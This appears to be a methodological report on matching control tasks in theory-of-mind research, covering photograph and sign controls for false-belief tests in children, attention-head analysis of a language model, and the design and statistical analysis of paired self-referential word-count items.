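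*Understanding the Mind or Predicting Signal-Dependent Action?* (Bowler, Briskman and colleagues, 2005) describes a task with a driverless toy train. A plane landed on a yellow or blue pad, and a light of the matching colour determined the train's route. On the test trial, the plane was on one pad but the light showed the other colour, and the child had to predict where the train would go. In a second experiment, a toy bird landed first and turned on the misleading light. In both experiments, performance on the train task correlated strongly with performance on the false-belief task among autistic and typically developing children, and the two tasks were about equally difficult. *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false* (Perner and Leekam, 2008) treats such results as a challenge to the idea that autistic children have difficulty only with mental states.

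One objection was that children might imagine a driver or treat the train as a character, as in *Thomas the Tank Engine*. The control would then still contain the feature it was meant to remove, much as the 2024 controls still contained the words "this sentence". Bowler and colleagues replied that a train with a mind of its own could see the plane and would ignore the misleading light. But the children who sent the train to the plane were mostly those who failed the false-belief task.

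Iao and Leekam (2014), in *Non-Specificity and Theory of Mind*, compared belief, sign and photograph tasks that used little language. In the sign task, an electric signpost turned towards the box containing an object, then a woman unplugged the signpost and swapped the boxes. Eighteen autistic children did significantly worse than 18 typically developing children on the belief and sign tasks, but not on the photograph task.

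This is weaker evidence than it seems that signs are the better match. The groups differed significantly on two tasks and not on the third, but that doesn't establish that the gap between them depended on the task. The direct test of that gave p = 0.10. Extra trials that tested memory alone also showed that the photograph task demanded less of memory, so it may have been easier for reasons unrelated to whether a representation is outdated or false.

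Many researchers kept using photograph stories. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* counts 15 brain-imaging studies that compared them with belief stories. A more recent review, *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*, still describes the two kinds of story as matched on "inaccurate content", which critics dispute.

A control can also become harder as solvers improve. Children who have learned to pass false-belief tasks often start to fail true-belief controls, in which the character has seen everything. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True…*, discuss the possibility that children suspect a trick because the question is so trivial. A capable language model might likewise answer a very plain control as if it were a trick question.

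### The photograph control in a language model

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) used belief and photograph stories to study how Qwen2.5-14B reaches its answers. It also used short Python programs in which a second variable was either a copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes, or another name for the same list, which changes with it.

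The researchers copied the outputs of individual attention heads, components that move information between tokens, from one prompt's run into another's. Mostly the same heads responded to a mismatch between old and current information in all three tasks. An adjustment calculated from the photograph stories shifted Qwen's answers about beliefs slightly more than one calculated from the belief stories. The model therefore seems to use general mechanisms for at least part of the false-belief task.

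However, a photograph and a copied list are both outdated rather than false. The shared heads may track only whether the answer should be the old or the current value, not whether a belief is mistaken. Stories about false signs would be a useful addition.

Another problem with the stories was that the outdated answer was always the location mentioned first. Sahin and colleagues could separate an answer's being outdated from its position only in the programs, where the heads' activity followed the difference between a copy and a second name much more closely than the position of the answer. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses better-balanced stories. Sean Trott and colleagues had turned 12 templates into 192 passages, each of which mentions both locations twice. Across the set, either location can come first or last.

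### A closer pair for "this sentence"

The same principles can improve on the 2024 controls. The pair below is an illustration written for this report.

- Self-referential: "The number of words in this sentence is nine. The old dog slept by the fire."
- Control: "The number of words in the next sentence is seven. The old dog slept by the fire."

Both claims are true. Each item has two sentences, so in both versions the solver has to choose which one to count. The sentence about the dog makes no claim about itself, so nothing in the control requires self-reference.

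Counting the wrong sentence also leads to the wrong verdict. In the self-referential item, a solver who counts the words about the dog gets seven and rejects a true claim. In the control, a solver who counts the first sentence gets ten and does the same. The false versions can work the same way:

| Version | True claim | False claim | Words in the right sentence | Words in the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
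| Self-referential | "this sentence is nine" | "this sentence is seven" | 9 | 7 |
| Control | "the next sentence is seven" | "the next sentence is ten" | 7 | 10 |

A solver that always counts the wrong sentence would score 0%, while one that guesses would score about 50%. The score would therefore distinguish the two problems, at least in a model that has only one of them.

Asking the model for the number of words gives more information than asking whether the claim is true. The claim should then contain a number that matches neither sentence's word count, such as "twelve", so that copying it doesn't look like counting.

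| Answer | Self-referential item | Control item |
|---|---|---|
| Correct count | 9 | 7 |
| Count of the other sentence | 7 | 10 |
| Count of both sentences together | 16 | 17 |
| Number copied from the claim | 12 | 12 |

An answer of eight to the self-referential item would suggest that the solver left out the last word, but it could also be an ordinary miscount.

A model has to count nine words in one version of this pair and seven in the other, and it may be much better at one of those numbers. The control could instead be "The number of words in the next sentence is nine. The old dog slept all night by the fire." Both counts are then nine, but the second sentence is two words longer than in the self-referential item. Alternatively, the tester could use the same second sentence in both versions of each pair and vary its length across pairs, so that the self-referential count is larger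 in half the pairs and smaller in the rest.

The versions also differ in position, because the solver must count the first sentence in one and the second in the other. A model that always counts the first sentence would seem good at self-reference. A tester could balance this by putting the dog sentence first in half the pairs and changing "next" to "previous" in their controls. In those pairs, the model also reads the dog sentence before the claim about it, so the tester could fairly compare the probabilities of two endings.

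### What else to match

Both versions should have the same instructions, such as "Is the claim about the number of words true or false?" If the prompt includes worked examples, those should also be the same, with equal numbers of self-referential and ordinary claims and equal numbers of true and false answers.

The self-referential item has 16 words and its control has 17. Writing "this very sentence is ten" would make the lengths equal, but "very" might draw the model's attention to the self-reference. A one-word difference is probably less harmful than a hint in only one version. Token counts can differ even when word counts don't, so the tester should check both.

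True and false claims should be equally common in each version, but this doesn't rule out every shortcut. In four of the five trials in Iao and Leekam's tasks, the correct box was the one the clue didn't indicate, so a child could do well by always choosing the other box. A child using this strategy would fail the fifth trial, where the clue was right. Children gave 178 correct answers on the main test trials and had failed the corresponding trial with a correct clue in only 15 of those cases, so few of those answers could have come from the shortcut. In the word-count pairs, the larger number shouldn't always be correct, and the false claims shouldn't always use the other sentence's count. A few items with unrelated numbers would prevent a model from exploiting that pattern.

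Each item should also go into a new conversation. If the model sees the control just before the self-referential version, it may reuse its earlier answer.

### Counting the pairs that split

Suppose that a model answers 95 pairs as follows:

| | Passed self-referential item | Failed self-referential item |
|---|---|---|
| Passed control | 51 | 20 |
| Failed control | 8 | 16 |

The model scored 74.7% on the controls and 62.1% on the self-referential items, a control difference of 12.6 points. This difference comes entirely from the 28 split pairs, in which the model passed only one of the two items. In the other 67 pairs, it passed both or failed both.

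McNemar's test checks whether the split pairs are more lopsided than chance would make them. If the two versions were equally hard, a split pair would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. The exact form of the test calculates how often 28 fair tosses would be at least this uneven in either direction:

p = 2 × P(8 or fewer heads in 28 tosses) ≈ 0.036

A difference this large would be fairly unusual if the versions were equally hard. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 23 points, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large.

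An unpaired test of the two scores would give p ≈ 0.06, because it doesn't account for the model's tendency to pass or fail both members of a pair. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by some sentences being harder than others.

The children who took the belief and photograph tasks also produced 28 split results, but these divided 16 to 12. The exact test gives p ≈ 0.57, so there is no good evidence that one task was harder. However, McNemar's test doesn't show whether the same children failed both tasks. To judge a control, a tester also needs to check how often the results agree, which in this case was only slightly more than expected by chance.

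McNemar's test needs one result for each version in a pair. If every item has a true and a false form, the tester can count a pass only when the model judges both correctly. A model that always answers "True" then passes no items, and one that guesses at random passes 25% of the time. Treating the true and false forms as separate pairs would exaggerate the amount of evidence, and so would counting ten runs of the same item as ten items.

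### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs a test needs depends on the size of the difference and on how many pairs split. If 30% of pairs split, a test needs about 60 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The number needed roughly quadruples each time the difference halves, to about 240 pairs for a 10-point difference and about 950 for a 5-point one.

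With 95 pairs, a true effect like the one in the example would reach p < 0.05 only about 60% of the time. About 150 pairs would raise this to 80%. A non-significant result from 95 pairs is therefore weak evidence that self-reference makes no difference.

Because of the floor effect, testing weak models takes many more pairs. Under the guessing model, if a model has the prerequisite skills for 80% of items and handles the self-reference on half of those, the difference is 20 points, and 60 pairs are enough to detect it. If a model has the skills for only 10% of items and again handles the self-reference on half of those, the difference is 2.5 points. Because it guesses so often, it also gets one item right and the other wrong in nearly half the pairs, so detecting the difference would take about 6,000 pairs. Choosing easier prerequisites is more practical than writing thousands of items.

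Items made from the same template don't count as fully independent either. The 192 belief passages come from 12 templates, with 16 passages each. If results within a template had a correlation of only 0.1, the 192 passages would provide about as much information as 77 independent ones:

192 / (1 + 15 × 0.1) ≈ 77

Changing "dog" to "cat" in the word-count pair would create another item but add very little evidence. Items with new sentence structures or different kinds of claims would add more evidence.

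### Comparing several models and prompts

A tester who runs 20 independent comparisons with no real differences has about a 64% chance of finding at least one with p < 0.05. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025. At that threshold, the example's 20-to-8 division would no longer be significant, and 28 split pairs would have to divide at least 23 to 5. It is often better to choose one main comparison before running the test and treat the rest as exploratory.

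A claim that two models differ needs its own test. If one model's control difference is significant and another's isn't, the two differences may still be nearly equal. Similarly, the p-values for autistic children didn't establish that signs and photographs affected them differently.

Perner and colleagues used a suitable method to test whether directing attention helped more with photographs than with beliefs. For each task, they gave a child +1 for answering only the directed version correctly, −1 for answering only the undirected version correctly, and 0 otherwise. They then subtracted the belief score from the photograph score. Twelve children had a positive result and three a negative one, a significant imbalance.

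To compare two models, a tester can score each pair +1 if the model passed only the control and −1 if it passed only the self-referential item. The tester then subtracts one model's score from the other's on each pair and applies the same sign test to the differences. The Chapmans' warning about general ability still holds, so a significant result doesn't prove that one model has a special problem with self-reference.

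### Dropping pairs after a failed control

Discarding pairs in which the model fails the control creates a bias against self-reference, even though such a failure probably means the model lacks a prerequisite skill.

Suppose a model has the prerequisite skills for half the items, guesses on the other half with a 50% chance of being right, and has no trouble with self-reference. On average it scores 75% on both versions, so the true difference is zero. Now suppose the tester keeps only the pairs whose control the model passed. Out of 100 pairs, that leaves 75, of which the model passed 50 through skill and 25 by luck. On the self-referential versions, it would get all 50 of the first group right but only about half of the other 25, for a score of 62.5 out of 75, or 83%. Its control score would be 100% because the tester removed every failure, so the selection alone produces a gap of 17 points.

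Selecting pairs in which the model passed the self-referential item would create the same gap in the opposite direction. Either way, which pairs are selected depends partly on luck with one version, and that luck doesn't carry over to the other.

The tester can solve the problem by using one control to choose the pairs and a second, with different wording, for the comparison. In the example, the model would then score 83% on both the second control and the self-referential items, provided its guesses were independent. Alternatively, the tester can keep every pair and use the guessing formulas to estimate how many items the model has the skills to answer.

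It is safer to exclude participants based on comprehension questions that aren't scored. In their first experiment, Bowler and colleagues excluded 15 children who couldn't say where the plane was, what colour the light had been, or where the marble in the false-belief story was or had been. These questions were separate from the predictions they scored. They used the same rule in the second experiment but didn't systematically record how many children they excluded, which makes it harder to judge how selective the sample was.

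### Equal gaps at different score levels

The same gap can mean different things at different score levels, and the way a tester measures gaps can also reverse how models rank. The next table compares two imaginary models. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong one. Among items where the prerequisites are in place, r is the estimated share on which the model also handles the self-reference.

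| | Control | Self-referential | Control difference | Control odds ÷ self-referential odds | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 19 ÷ 9 = 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Model Y | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 3 ÷ 1.86 = 1.6 | 0.60 |

Model Y seems to have more trouble with self-reference when judged by the control difference and r, but Model X seems to have more when judged by the odds, because its error rate doubled from 5% to 10%.

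The choice of measure depends on how errors arise. Comparing odds makes sense if the chance of success follows a formula like the one above for ability and difficulty, in which scores can fall to zero. On two-choice items, r is usually more suitable because it allows for guessing. Publishing the four counts for each model, rather than only the control difference, would let readers calculate any of these measures.

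A difference between two groups is more robust when each group finds a different task harder. In Leslie and Thaiss's 1992 data, shown in a Macmillan textbook figure, autistic children did much better on picture tests than on belief tests, while typically developing four-year-olds did better on belief tests. Rescaling the scores can change the size of such gaps but not their direction. General weakness is also an unlikely explanation, because the autistic children did very well on the test that the other children found harder. We can therefore be fairly confident that the two tests affected the groups differently, but whether the difference came from reasoning about minds or about falseness depended on the choice of control.
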